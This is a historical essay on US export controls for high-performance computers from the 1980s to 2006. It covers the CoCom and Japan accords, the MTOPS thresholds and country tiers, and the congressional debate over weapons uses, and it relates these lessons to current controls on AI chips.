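# US Export Controls on High-Performance Computers in the 1990s and What They Foresaw About AI Chips

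## How the United States controlled computer exports before 1991

The United States has restricted sales of computers abroad since the early Cold War, and from the mid-1980s it kept a separate, stricter set of rules for the fastest ones. The rules at the time called these machines supercomputers. The later term is high-performance computer (HPC), which means a computer, or a set of linked computers, fast enough to fall under the special rules. An American company needed the government's permission to export one, and the buyer often had to accept conditions on what the machine would be used for and who could use it. A computer counted as a supercomputer if its speed, measured in calculations per second, was above a set threshold. As ordinary computers kept passing that threshold, the government raised it repeatedly through the 1990s, while manufacturers, members of Congress and specialists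 in nuclear proliferation argued over how high it should be and whether there should be one at all.

That dispute matters again because of artificial intelligence. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, restricted sales of advanced computing chips to China. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restated the purpose as stopping exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. Another BIS rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sorted countries into tiers with different conditions for each, though the government has since dropped it. Thresholds and country tiers were also the main tools of the 1990s computer rules, so people arguing about chip controls look to that decade for evidence of how well such tools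 last. President Clinton observed in his *Statement on Export Controls on High-Performance Computers and Semiconductors* (1999) that computing power that once filled a room and cost millions had become commonplace, but how far AI chips resemble those older supercomputers is still an open question.

### The machines

Around 1990, the word "supercomputer" brought to mind a large machine, built in small numbers, that cost tens of millions of dollars and did arithmetic faster than anything else on the market. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments that remains the fullest account of the early rules, describes the older meaning of the term in roughly this way. Engineers rated such machines in Mflops, or millions of floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one step of the kind of arithmetic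 that scientific calculation needs. The Cray-1, which Cray Research released in the mid-1970s, had a theoretical peak of 160 Mflops.

The classic supercomputer was a vector machine. To add two columns of a thousand numbers, an ordinary, or scalar, computer needs a separate instruction for each pair. A vector computer applies one instruction to a whole run of numbers, which suits the long, repetitive calculations of aerodynamics or weather forecasting. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) stress in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, written for Congress, that all of this power sat inside a single machine.

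A parallel computer gets its speed by dividing work among many processors that calculate at the same time and combine their results, so no single processor has to be especially fast. The processors may share one cabinet, or they may be in separate computers joined by a network, an arrangement called clustering. American military researchers were combining computers in this way in the 1960s, but the practice became widespread among commercial users only by the 1990s. This timing helps explain why the officials who wrote the early rules had in mind a few identifiable machines, almost all of them American, and did not yet think of computing power as something a buyer could assemble from parts.

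### Licences, CoCom and its successor

A computer that forecasts the weather can also help design a warhead, so it is a dual-use good, one with both civilian and military uses. To export a dual-use good on the control list, a company applies to the Commerce Department for an export licence, which permits it to ship a given item to a given buyer. In some cases, a licence exception lets the company ship without a licence if it certifies that the stated conditions are met.

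An export licence requirement achieves little if an ally sells the same machine. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep Western goods and technology from strengthening the Eastern bloc's military. The White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1991) lists its members as the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members met regularly in Paris and kept a common list of restricted goods. The committee could block a sale that a member government wanted to allow.

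Soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, CoCom's members could no longer agree on which countries to control, and they dissolved it on 31 March 1994 (Bureau of Export Administration 1994). The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, is voluntary and much looser. Members report their transfers of dual-use goods twice a year and tell one another about certain refusals, but each makes its own licensing decisions, which no other member can overrule. As McLoughlin and Fergusson point out, nothing prohibits one member from selling what another has just refused to sell. The computer controls of the later 1990s therefore lacked the multilateral veto that had backed those of the 1980s, as do the controls on AI chips.

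### Personal computers leave the rules

Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer bound for a communist state needed the Commerce Department's explicit approval. How readily the department gave it depended on politics. Goodman and colleagues recall that under President Ford, the Control Data Corporation could sell several large Cyber machines to the Soviet oil and gas industries, and the government approved other systems for Soviet air traffic control and for a truck plant on the Kama River. Presidents Carter and Reagan then cancelled a number of high-end sales in response to Soviet human rights policy and the invasion of Afghanistan.

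By contrast, the United States eased its restrictions on exports to China in late 1983. In 1984 American companies filed more than 9,600 licence applications for that market, twice as many as the year before. The US International Trade Commission reported in 1985 that non-sensitive cases were taking almost three months and harder ones almost six. Most of the non-sensitive cases also had to go through CoCom, where American requests made up 64 per cent of the delegates' caseload. Some observers worried that the China cases were distracting the committee from the Soviet bloc. Case-by-case licensing was thus under strain well before anyone proposed applying it to tens of thousands of fast desktop machines.

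Personal computers made the controls much harder to enforce, because factories around the world were making millions of them and no government could track each one to its final owner. On 31 December 1984 Commerce published rules, agreed in CoCom that summer, that freed the simplest models from control. Accounts differ on which models these were. Goodman and colleagues, writing a decade later, include the IBM PC-XT among the machines freed in January 1985. But the San Francisco Chronicle's *New Export Rules for Computers* (1985) listed the PC XT and Apple's Macintosh as still controlled for the Soviet bloc, and the Apple II, the Kaypro and the Radio Shack Model 100 as free. The US International Trade Commission likewise described the freed machines as "certain 8-bit computers", a class below the XT.

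The IBM PC, the standard office computer, seems to have needed a licence for export to the Soviet bloc until 1987. In *Computer Export Bar Is Eased*, published in the New York Times that August, Sanger (1987) reported that the allies would let ordinary personal computers go to the bloc without licences for the first time from September. The change raised the limit on "processing data rate", an older measure of speed that the rules then used, from 2 to 6.5. The IBM PC and XT, which scored about 5.2, now fell under the limit, though IBM had stopped making both the year before.

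Officials told Sanger the change was practical because the Soviets were already getting the machines, usually through Taiwan and Hong Kong, where small workshops built copies by the hundreds of thousands. Stephen Bryen, who ran export controls at the Defense Department, was reluctant to loosen them but accepted this change because he thought finished machines were the wrong thing to worry about. "The Russians don't want to buy machines, they want to build machines," he said, and the West would continue to deny them the tools to do that.

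In these years the government was easing controls on low-end computers and concentrating on high-end ones. The rules that freed the Apple II also tightened the licensing of ruggedised computers, more powerful minicomputers and strategically sensitive software. In January 1985 the Reagan administration gave the Defense Department a say over sales of computers, chips and other sensitive goods to as many as 15 non-communist countries, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on to the Soviet bloc.

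### The accord with Japan

American firms were almost the only source of supercomputers until Japanese manufacturers became serious competitors in the early 1980s. After that, an American refusal would have little effect if the buyer could turn to Japan, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to regulate exports of these machines jointly. The accord reached beyond the communist states covered by CoCom, and for most of the time it was in force, it was aimed mainly at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to countries outside the Soviet bloc.

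For seven years the two governments informally coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, using a list and terms that appeared in no published American regulation. A new model was added to the list when it exceeded 100 Mflops. The Commerce Department led an interagency working group that settled each case with the few American manufacturers, deciding what counted as a supercomputer and what conditions the buyer had to accept.

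The secrecy made manufacturers suspicious. They came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary and believed that the Japanese government was letting its own companies sell in markets that the US government had closed to them. Johnston (1998) traces this complaint about Japan through these years in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*. The firms that made it had sales to lose, but they could not check whether it was true because the agreement was unpublished.

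Still, Johnston judges that the system worked until the mid- to late 1980s, because the machines were large, few existed, and they needed the maker's engineers for years after delivery. Goodman and colleagues go further and call the Cold War controls on fast computers effective "beyond reasonable expectations", since few cases of successful covert purchase had come to light. Other purchases may have gone undiscovered, but a supercomputer was hard to hide, and the state of Soviet computing at the end of the Cold War is consistent with their verdict. According to the National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), Soviet factories were still making enhanced copies of older IBM and Digital Equipment machines, and a lack of suitable components was holding back the Soviets' own high-performance designs.

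### What a safeguard plan required

A licence for a supercomputer usually came with a safeguard plan, a set of conditions that bound the buyer after delivery. The plan was mainly aimed at what the National Academies subpanel called "diversion-in-place", in which the computer stays at its stated location, such as a weather institute, but someone runs weapons calculations on it. This was a natural worry about the Cray that India bought for weather forecasting. Checking the computer's location would not reveal such misuse, so the safeguards covered how the computer was used. Early safeguards included 24-hour surveillance, software that recorded the computer's activity, and limits on which staff could use it.

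BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a standard plan from the 2000s, gives a good idea of how detailed such plans are. The buyer promises not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, for missiles able to carry weapons of mass destruction, or for chemical or biological weapons plants. It may not move or upgrade the machine without American permission. Security staff monitor the system 24 hours a day, approve every user, change passwords at unpredictable intervals, and inspect programs where necessary, removing any that break the terms of the licence. They keep two years of usage logs. Nobody may run programs from a remote terminal without BIS's approval, and American officials may inspect the site, including its software and logs, at short notice.

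A safeguard plan costs little compared with a machine worth tens of millions of dollars, and the buyer of such a machine has a computing staff while the seller already has people on site. For a workstation, the same plan would be impractical. It also depends on the people who keep the logs being honest, or on inspectors being good enough to catch them if they are not. The National Academies subpanel thought such safeguards worked best against the physical removal of a machine, and advised against relying on them where violations would be hard to detect. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required safeguard plans for computers.

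### From a private list to a public number

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the Commerce Department to publicly define a supercomputer. In December 1988 the department proposed a threshold of 160 Mflops, with a standard formula for calculating a machine's speed. The threshold matched the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a design then more than ten years old.

Industry objected that this was too low, and in January 1990 the Commerce Department proposed three levels, which Markoff (1990) described in *U.S. Supercomputer Makers Challenge Export Proposal*. Any computer above 100 Mflops would need a licence. Safeguards would begin at 150 Mflops for most countries and at 300 for 23 allies, while the Warsaw Pact states would remain under embargo. IBM protested that the 100-Mflops threshold would classify most of its large commercial machines as supercomputers, and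 executives predicted that some desktop computers would exceed the proposed thresholds by the end of the year.

The American Electronics Association, a trade group, wanted a threshold that adjusted automatically. It proposed averaging the peak speeds of the two most powerful computers on the market and requiring a security plan only above a fixed share of that average. The share would be 25 per cent for sales to Western industrial countries and 10 per cent for countries outside that group or outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposal was self-interested, since it would have freed many products from controls. But the National Academies subpanel, which wanted to keep controls on true supercomputers, also favoured a threshold that rose with the technology. It warned that keeping the static threshold would increase the number of sites to be policed from a few hundred to tens of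 thousands, more than any agency could handle.

By late 1990 the accord with Japan also needed revision, because several European companies looked ready to enter the business and were not bound by it. American and Japanese officials renegotiated it between March and June 1991. They stopped naming specific machines and instead defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. MTOPS is the unit of Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), a measure CoCom had adopted in 1990, which estimates the most operations a computer could carry out in a second. CTP counts other kinds of arithmetic as well as floating-point and adjusts for the length of the numbers involved. For scientific machines one MTOPS was roughly one Mflops, so the new threshold was only slightly higher than the 160 Mflops of 1988.

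The United States and Japan now each had 30 days to review the other's licence applications. Exports between the two needed no safeguards, and the detailed American rules of 1992 set graduated requirements for all other countries. Britain and France faced minimal requirements, while countries such as South Korea and Sweden had to supply a safeguard plan. Others also needed a certificate from their own government. Every safeguard formally applied to countries such as Iran, but licence applications for them were usually denied.

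Announcing the agreement, Fitzwater (1991), in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls*, said the controls were aimed at the development of nuclear weapons and missiles. The following March, President Bush (1992), in *Message to the Congress Reporting on the National Emergency*, added cryptology (the making and breaking of codes), strategic defence and "submarine warfare", which Goodman and colleagues take to mean hunting submarines. A single speed limit had to cover all of these uses, though the concern about bombs and missiles pointed to states trying to build a first arsenal, while codebreaking and submarine hunting had been concerns in the long contest with Moscow.

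At first exporters seemed pleased with the agreement, which released some systems outright, including a small Cray model, and with the government's promise of a more open process. Their satisfaction lasted about one product cycle. Soon after his election, Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a California workstation company, where an employee challenged him to raise the threshold. She told him the company was already building workstations that exceeded it.

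## The thresholds and country tiers of 1991 to 2006

In 1993 the Clinton administration set out to raise the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but under its accord with Japan it could not set the number alone. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, who describe the American move as unilateral, Japan protested and would accept only 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) used the agreed 1,500 in its regulation, *Computers* (1994), and noted there that the United States was still seeking 2,000. The new threshold took effect on 24 February 1994.

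Officials had expected to review the threshold again within 18 to 24 months. In their 1995 review, they concluded that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be on open sale worldwide within two years, a forecast that came largely from the Stanford study, and that machines at 10,000 MTOPS and above had many strategic uses. The administration set different thresholds for different countries and dropped the word "supercomputer" from the regulations.

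### The four tiers

President Clinton announced the new system on 6 October 1995, and it took effect on 22 January 1996. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) placed every country in one of four computer tiers. Tier 1 covered Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia and New Zealand, and American companies could sell any computer there without a licence. Tier 2 covered most of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia, along with South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Poland and Hungary. Companies needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to these countries, and the bureau said it would generally grant one.

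Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, whose roughly 50 members included China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Saudi Arabia. Companies needed a licence to sell these countries computers above 2,000 MTOPS if the buyer was military or worked on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and above 7,000 MTOPS for all other buyers. Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, where the near-total embargo on computers continued. Even for Syria and Sudan, which had the mildest terms in the tier, the licence requirement began at 6 MTOPS.

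The General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress, later reviewed how the administration had set the tiers and thresholds. According to its report *Export Controls* (1998), officials assigned countries to tiers by six criteria, including a country's weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. Some assignments were inconsistent. The published rule listed Laos in both tier 2 and tier 3, and Hong Kong stayed in tier 2 after its return to China, a tier 3 country. The civilian threshold for tier 3 rested on a market forecast, but the military threshold had no documented basis. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set it at 2,000 MTOPS when the Stanford study had judged machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS to be already beyond control.

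The government revised these levels five more times before it stopped using CTP. The table lists the levels in MTOPS, with each change's announcement and effective dates. Before 1996 a single threshold defined a supercomputer for every destination.

| Announced | Took effect | Tier 2 | Tier 3, civilian buyers | Tier 3, military buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1992 (detailed rules) | 195 | 195 | 195 |
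| 1993 | 24 February 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 6 October 1995 | 22 January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 3 August 1999 (military: 23 January 2000) | 20,000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| 1 February 2000 | At once; rule published 10 March (military: August 2000) | 33,000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 3 August 2000 | Rule published 13 October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 January 2001 | 19 January 2001 | No limit (merged into tier 1) | 85,000 | 85,000 |
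| 2 January 2002 | 5 March 2002 | No limit | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| December 2005 (Wassenaar) | 2006 | No limit | APP replaces CTP | APP replaces CTP |

The separate military threshold ended in 2000. Buyers connected with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles still needed a licence for a computer of any speed.

### What an exporter had to do

Under the tier system, a company had to decide for itself whether it needed a licence, so it took over much of the work of examining the buyer from officials. It calculated the machine's CTP and looked up the buyer's country. If the country was in tier 3 and the machine fell between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the company also had to find out who the buyer was and how the buyer would use the computer. If it found no military or weapons connection, it could ship under a licence exception, first called General License G-CTP and soon renamed License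 Exception CTP. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS. A company could send it to a civilian user in India under the general licence, but would need an individual licence to send it to an Indian missile laboratory.

The buyer could not resell the machine without American approval, and nationals of the tier 4 countries could not use it, in person or over a network. For every computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more exported to any country, the exporter had to record the shipment date, the name and address of the end user and of each intermediary, the machine's CTP, the number shipped, the intended use and the price. Exporters also sent the Commerce Department quarterly reports on the machines they had shipped without a licence.

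Judging the buyer was the hard part. Unlike government officials, a sales office in Beijing could not check a Chinese institute against intelligence files. Commerce published a list of warning signs and offered to look into doubtful customers if a company asked. Even so, some people in both industry and government told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, especially China.

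Licensing fell quickly under the new rules. Commerce issued 395 licences for high-performance computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in fiscal year 1997, while applications fell from 459 to 125. Refusals were rare, with one in 1995 and six in 1997. Exports of these machines rose from 301 to 3,330 over the same two years, and fewer licences were issued because most sales no longer needed one. Nearly three-quarters of the machines went to tier 1, where no licence was required, and about 85 per cent were rated between 2,000 and 5,000 MTOPS, a range that civilian buyers in any of the first three tiers could receive without one. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain the whole change. But almost 96 per cent of exports in the first two years went out without an individual licence, including 77 machines to China and 19 to India.

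Those numbers are small, since Tier 3 countries together received only 220 of the 3,967 machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997. The exports still caused trouble in Congress, because a few of the machines shipped without licences ended up in places they should not have.

### Congress adds a ten-day wait

In 1997 Congress received reports that Russian and Chinese military research centres, including nuclear weapons laboratories, had obtained American computers. The best-documented case involved IBM machines at Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory that had designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. An IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty to 17 violations over sales to a Russian nuclear laboratory and was fined the maximum, $8.5 million. According to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997), the 1997 reports prompted legislators to reverse part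 of what the White House had done in 1995.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997, dealt with computers in sections 1211 to 1215. Section 1211 required a company to notify Commerce before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, even to a civilian buyer. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, Energy and State Departments within a day. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the notice was treated as a licence application. If none did, the company could ship on the eleventh day.

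The same section slowed future increases. Before raising the 2,000 MTOPS threshold, the President had to send Congress a report on the extent to which computers at the new level were available from foreign countries, all their militarily significant uses, and what those uses would mean for American security. The new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after the report. Removing a country from tier 3 took 120 days. Section 1212 required a list of every export above 2,000 MTOPS since January 1996, and section 1213 required the government to verify each such export to tier 3 after delivery. Section 1214 ordered a study from GAO, and section 1215 named the committees that would receive the reports.

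The Act became law months before the House created the Cox Committee in 1998, so it could not have been partly a response to that committee, as McLoughlin and Fergusson say it was. The committee, led by Representative Christopher Cox, investigated transfers of technology to China and issued its public report in May 1999. It may have influenced an October 1999 amendment in which Congress told the President to seek better inspection terms from China.

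The administration disliked the new provisions. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, warned that the notices "could create a bureaucratic logjam", and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, complained that his staff would have to keep inspecting old machines indefinitely. *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*, from the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, disputed Berger's warning. It cited Reinsch's own testimony of April 1997 that companies were exporting only about two computers a week that the rule would cover.

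The figure of two a week was right for early 1997 but soon badly out of date. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 4,092 computers and upgrades above 2,000 MTOPS that the government approved for tier 3 between the Act's passage and late August 1999, or about 44 a week. The number of notices was lower, because one notice could cover several machines. Still, Berger's worry looks more reasonable in hindsight than when the Wisconsin Project answered it. In 1999 Congress partly met Reinsch's objection by letting the inspection threshold rise with the notice threshold.

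The notices led to few licences. GAO found that 141 of the 4,092 machines, or 3.4 per cent, needed a licence despite falling below the civilian threshold of 7,000 MTOPS, because the buyer or the use might be sensitive. The share was 70 per cent for India (79 of 113 machines) and 2.5 per cent for China, which received 1,924 machines. Perhaps most Chinese buyers were civilian, or perhaps neither the exporters nor the reviewing departments could identify those that were not. GAO's figures are consistent with either explanation.

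The 180-day wait explains the split dates in the table. The President could raise the licence threshold immediately on his own authority, but the notice level could not rise until the wait ended. In 1999 and early 2000 the administration delayed raising the military threshold to match. From August 1999 until late January 2000, an American company could sell a 12,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence but had to give notice of any computer above 2,000 MTOPS. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days. On 20 March 2001 the notice level reached 85,000 MTOPS, the same as the licence threshold, and the ten-day notice lost its purpose because any computer fast enough to require a notice now required a licence.

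### Desktop computers pass the old limits

By 1998 an ordinary PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II processor scored about 408 MTOPS, more than twice the level that had defined a supercomputer until early 1994. The following year single processors began to exceed 2,000 MTOPS. In 1999 GAO rated AMD's 700-megahertz Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and Motorola's 400-megahertz G4 at 2,469.

Apple used the G4 in its new Power Mac, which its 1999 advertising called a supercomputer. A television commercial surrounded the machine with tanks while a narrator announced that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. In fact, exporters could ship a Power Mac to Europe or Latin America with no formalities beyond record-keeping, and to a civilian in China after the ten-day notice. They needed a licence only for buyers in tier 3 with military or weapons connections. Still, the rule did by then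 cover a computer that people bought for home and office use. In January 2000 the government raised the levels for notices and military buyers to 6,500 MTOPS.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), which announced that increase, described computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less as uncontrollable because they were so widely sold. The bureau also promised routine reviews, which the administration planned to hold every six months. Because a new threshold would soon be out of date, officials began to set thresholds according to products that had not yet been released. They based the civilian threshold of 12,300 MTOPS on the expected speed of a computer with eight Intel processors of a type due in mid-2000.

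GAO agreed that processors were getting faster but doubted that eight-processor machines, which had come onto the market only in the summer of 1999, were as common as the administration implied. The Defense Department spoke of four- and eight-processor systems selling in the millions, but an industry study it had used forecast fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines and about 550,000 four-processor machines in 2000. When GAO asked the Commerce Department to define "widely available" and "controllability", Commerce replied that the terms required judgement. In May 2000 GAO's Harold Johnson told the Senate that the government had relaxed the controls based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, not on actual sales (Johnson 2000, in *Export Controls*).

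Manufacturers thought the increases came too slowly. The Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2001) reported 247 licences approved in fiscal year 2000, worth about $260 million, up from 75 two years earlier, probably because business servers were reaching the licensing threshold faster than the government could raise it. Sun Microsystems complained in particular about tier 2, where Commerce approved most applications, but only after full interagency reviews and long delays, and with complicated conditions on use. The company said this made American suppliers look unreliable.

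In October 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) raised the threshold to 45,000 MTOPS for tier 2 and 28,000 for tier 3. Three months later, the administration abolished tier 2. The bureau explained in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) that tier 2 countries posed no proliferation or security threat to the United States. It justified raising the tier 3 threshold to 85,000 MTOPS partly by the computing power that buyers could get from clusters of personal computers. In his last days in office, Clinton said he favoured ending the controls altogether but that the 1998 Act obliged him to keep them.

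Between January 1996 and March 2002 the civilian threshold for tier 3 rose 27-fold. Desktop computers improved at roughly the same pace, from 408 MTOPS for the Pentium II in 1998 to between 6,000 and 12,000 for most new models in 2004. But the threshold did not change for the first three and a half years, then rose five times in 31 months. Had the government kept the 1996 levels, many of the desktops on sale in 2004 would have needed a licence for any buyer in China, and the fastest would have needed one for South Korea. The six-month reviews prevented this, but they relied on industry's forecasts, one of which went wrong in 2002.

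### The Itanium forecast

In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group, asked Commerce to raise the threshold again. Intel was introducing the Itanium, a processor that scored about 6,500 MTOPS, and a server with 32 of them would come close to 190,000. In a report to Congress that December, the administration of George W. Bush predicted that such servers would be widely available early in 2002 and named ten companies as their makers. Industry representatives had told Defense Department officials that the machines would flood the market. On 2 January 2002 President Bush announced a new threshold of 190,000 MTOPS for tier 3.

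*Export Controls* (2002) reports that when GAO then asked the ten companies, only Unisys was making a 32-processor Itanium server by May. Some of the others planned to follow in 2003 or later and some not at all, because there was neither the software nor the demand for such powerful machines. A market research firm told GAO that no such server had shipped in the first quarter of the year. Even Hewlett-Packard, the biggest backer of Itanium, had nothing with more than 16 of the chips, according to IT World Canada. Commerce could have formally studied what foreign makers offered, but its officials told GAO they had not because industry had made its case informally. Senior officials added that the department lacked the resources.

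Commerce rejected GAO's criticism and said it had reviewed the market thoroughly. The State Department admitted that the report to Congress had gaps but thought its conclusion was sound, because buyers could link smaller computers together. This argument was reasonable, but the administration had not based its report on it, and an internal Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine.

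In 2001 Commerce received only 16 applications to export computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more. It turned down at most one, and six of those it approved were for sales to China. Manufacturers therefore had few sales to gain from the higher threshold. The government mainly gave up the chance to examine those buyers and attach conditions. GAO considered that a real loss because, by its account, restricted countries had trouble building their own computers of this power, and computers at or below the new level could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own military computing needs.

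The increase also made US controls looser than those of its partners, after years in which they had been stricter. In 1998, when members of the Wassenaar Arrangement proposed freeing all computers below 4,000 MTOPS, only the United States and Britain objected, according to the Department of Commerce. Two years later the members adopted an American proposal for a threshold of 28,000. When the United States raised its own threshold to 190,000 without waiting for them, American companies could export machines without a licence while Japanese and German competitors still needed permission to export similar ones. State Department officials feared that this would make agreement on other goods harder. The damage to cooperation on computers seems to have been slight, since the members raised the 28,000 threshold in December 2002.

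In January 2003 the Bush administration also removed the licence requirement for most exports of general-purpose microprocessors, which buyers could use to build such machines. It kept the requirement for military users in countries such as China and Russia and for countries it accused of supporting terrorism. The government still controlled finished computers by their MTOPS rating, even though civilian buyers in China could now get the processors without a licence. The rules of October 2022, by contrast, restricted the chips themselves.

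By this time industry and government both regarded MTOPS as a poor measure of a computer's performance, but it was written into the 1998 Act, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2005 to replace MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops, and the United States adopted the new measure in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) reproduces the President's notice to Congress that February, which still followed the procedure of section 1211 and also removed Bulgaria from the list of tier 3 countries.

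## The case for denial: what fast computers do for weapons programmes

Officials usually set export thresholds according to which computers would soon be on sale. Some legislators and specialists in weapons proliferation wanted them to start with what a rival could do with such a machine. They argued that fast computers help other countries build better warheads, missiles, aircraft and submarines, so the United States should examine each sale to a country of concern, refuse the dangerous ones and accept the lost business, even if a foreign company then made the sale.

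Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project, pressed this case in Congress for years. His *Testimony* (1999) recalls that he urged the House in the spring of 1997 to restore the controls that the administration had relaxed. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official who had reluctantly accepted the release of personal computers in 1987, took a harder line on faster machines. His *U.S. Policy on High Performance Computer Exports* (1999) called them vital and used "high performance computer" and "supercomputer" interchangeably, which the industry did not accept. Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona put the principle bluntly in a September 2001 debate, quoted by McLoughlin and Fergusson: "Nations which threaten our security interests should not be armed by the United States."

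The Cox Committee's public report gave the fullest account of the evidence, in a long chapter on computers. Its most detailed argument was about nuclear weapons.

### Speed and test data

A country can build a simple atomic bomb without a fast computer. Scientists designed the first ones with slide rules. Fast computers become valuable when a country wants to make a warhead smaller and lighter, or to check whether an old one still works. Designers use a program, called a code, that divides the weapon into a grid of small cells and calculates how heat, pressure and material move between them from one instant to the next.

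Nobody understands the physics well enough to trust such a code on its own, so designers run it on a weapon they have already exploded and compare the calculated result with the measured one. If the two agree, designers can rely on the code for similar designs, but they trust it less the more a new design differs from the tested one. A country that has never tested a weapon has nothing to check its code against, however fast its computer is. Few countries have test data, and they guard it closely.

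For a country that does have test data, a faster computer helps in two ways. Designers can run the same simulation many times, changing one value at a time, and still finish within a reasonable period. They can also make the model more realistic. A two-dimensional model treats the weapon as symmetrical around an axis, so that a flat slice can represent the whole. A crack or corrosion in an ageing part breaks that symmetry, and modelling it accurately requires a third dimension. This takes much more computation, because a grid with 100 cells along each side has 10,000 cells in two dimensions and a million in three.

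The Cox Committee judged computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS useful for two-dimensional models, though it admitted their exact value was unclear. It thought two-dimensional models might be enough for modest changes to a tested warhead. For a major change, or to predict the effects of age without testing, designers would need complete three-dimensional models and a computer of at least a million MTOPS. The committee took that figure from a Los Alamos scientist's briefing.

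The committee's figure of a million MTOPS is open to dispute. A table in McLoughlin and Fergusson, which draws on the 1995 Stanford study and its 1998 sequel, puts three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons at only 46,000 to 76,000 MTOPS. Perhaps the lower range covers parts of the problem and the higher figure covers a whole warhead. If the lower range is right, the 2002 threshold of 190,000 MTOPS let civilian buyers in China obtain a suitable machine without a licence. If the committee's figure is right, the fastest American computers that China had received by 1998, at up to 12,800 MTOPS, were nearly 80 times too slow.

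France's purchase supports the higher figure. Its Atomic Energy Commission had ordered a computer from Compaq to check the safety and reliability of French warheads without new tests. Dan Hoydysh of the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, the industry group, told a hearing in May 2000 that the machine would have 2,500 processors and run at about 5 million MTOPS (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers*, 2000). France may have bought more than the minimum, but the order gives some idea of how much computing a nuclear power with its own test data thought worth paying for.

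### Why China stood to gain most

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996, made computing more valuable to every nuclear power. A government that gives up explosive tests has to judge its warheads by simulation and by experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. China was developing a new generation of smaller warheads and had less test data than the United States. The Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, advised that China would need fast computers more than any other country if it kept to the ban.

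In December 1997 the House Committee on National Security told the Energy Department to assess sales of computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. The department finished in June 1998. According to GAO, its main conclusion was that such computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, especially under a test ban. India and Pakistan had both tested weapons that May, and the department thought data from those tests might let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Russia, with its long experience of testing, would gain less, mainly some added confidence in its existing stockpile. A country building its first weapons would probably manage only simple designs, for which personal computers were adequate.

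This finding supports a narrower case for denial than its supporters usually made. It justifies concern about China and, to a lesser degree, India and Pakistan. It gives little reason to think that limiting computers would stop a new country from getting the bomb, although that had been the main purpose of the accord with Japan. Milhollin (1998), in *Testimony*, argued that export controls "buy the time needed to turn a country off the nuclear weapon path", and pointed to Argentina and Brazil, which gave up nuclear weapons partly because controls had made them costly. But those controls covered many kinds of nuclear equipment, and the Energy Department's finding suggests that computers were among the less important items for a new weapons programme.

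Smaller warheads have clear military uses for an established nuclear power. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a 2001 paper in which Bryen argued that supercomputers could help China make warheads compact enough for cruise missiles, or for a single rocket carrying several warheads to separate targets. He also thought that good simulations could help a country hide its progress, because it would need fewer tests that others might detect.

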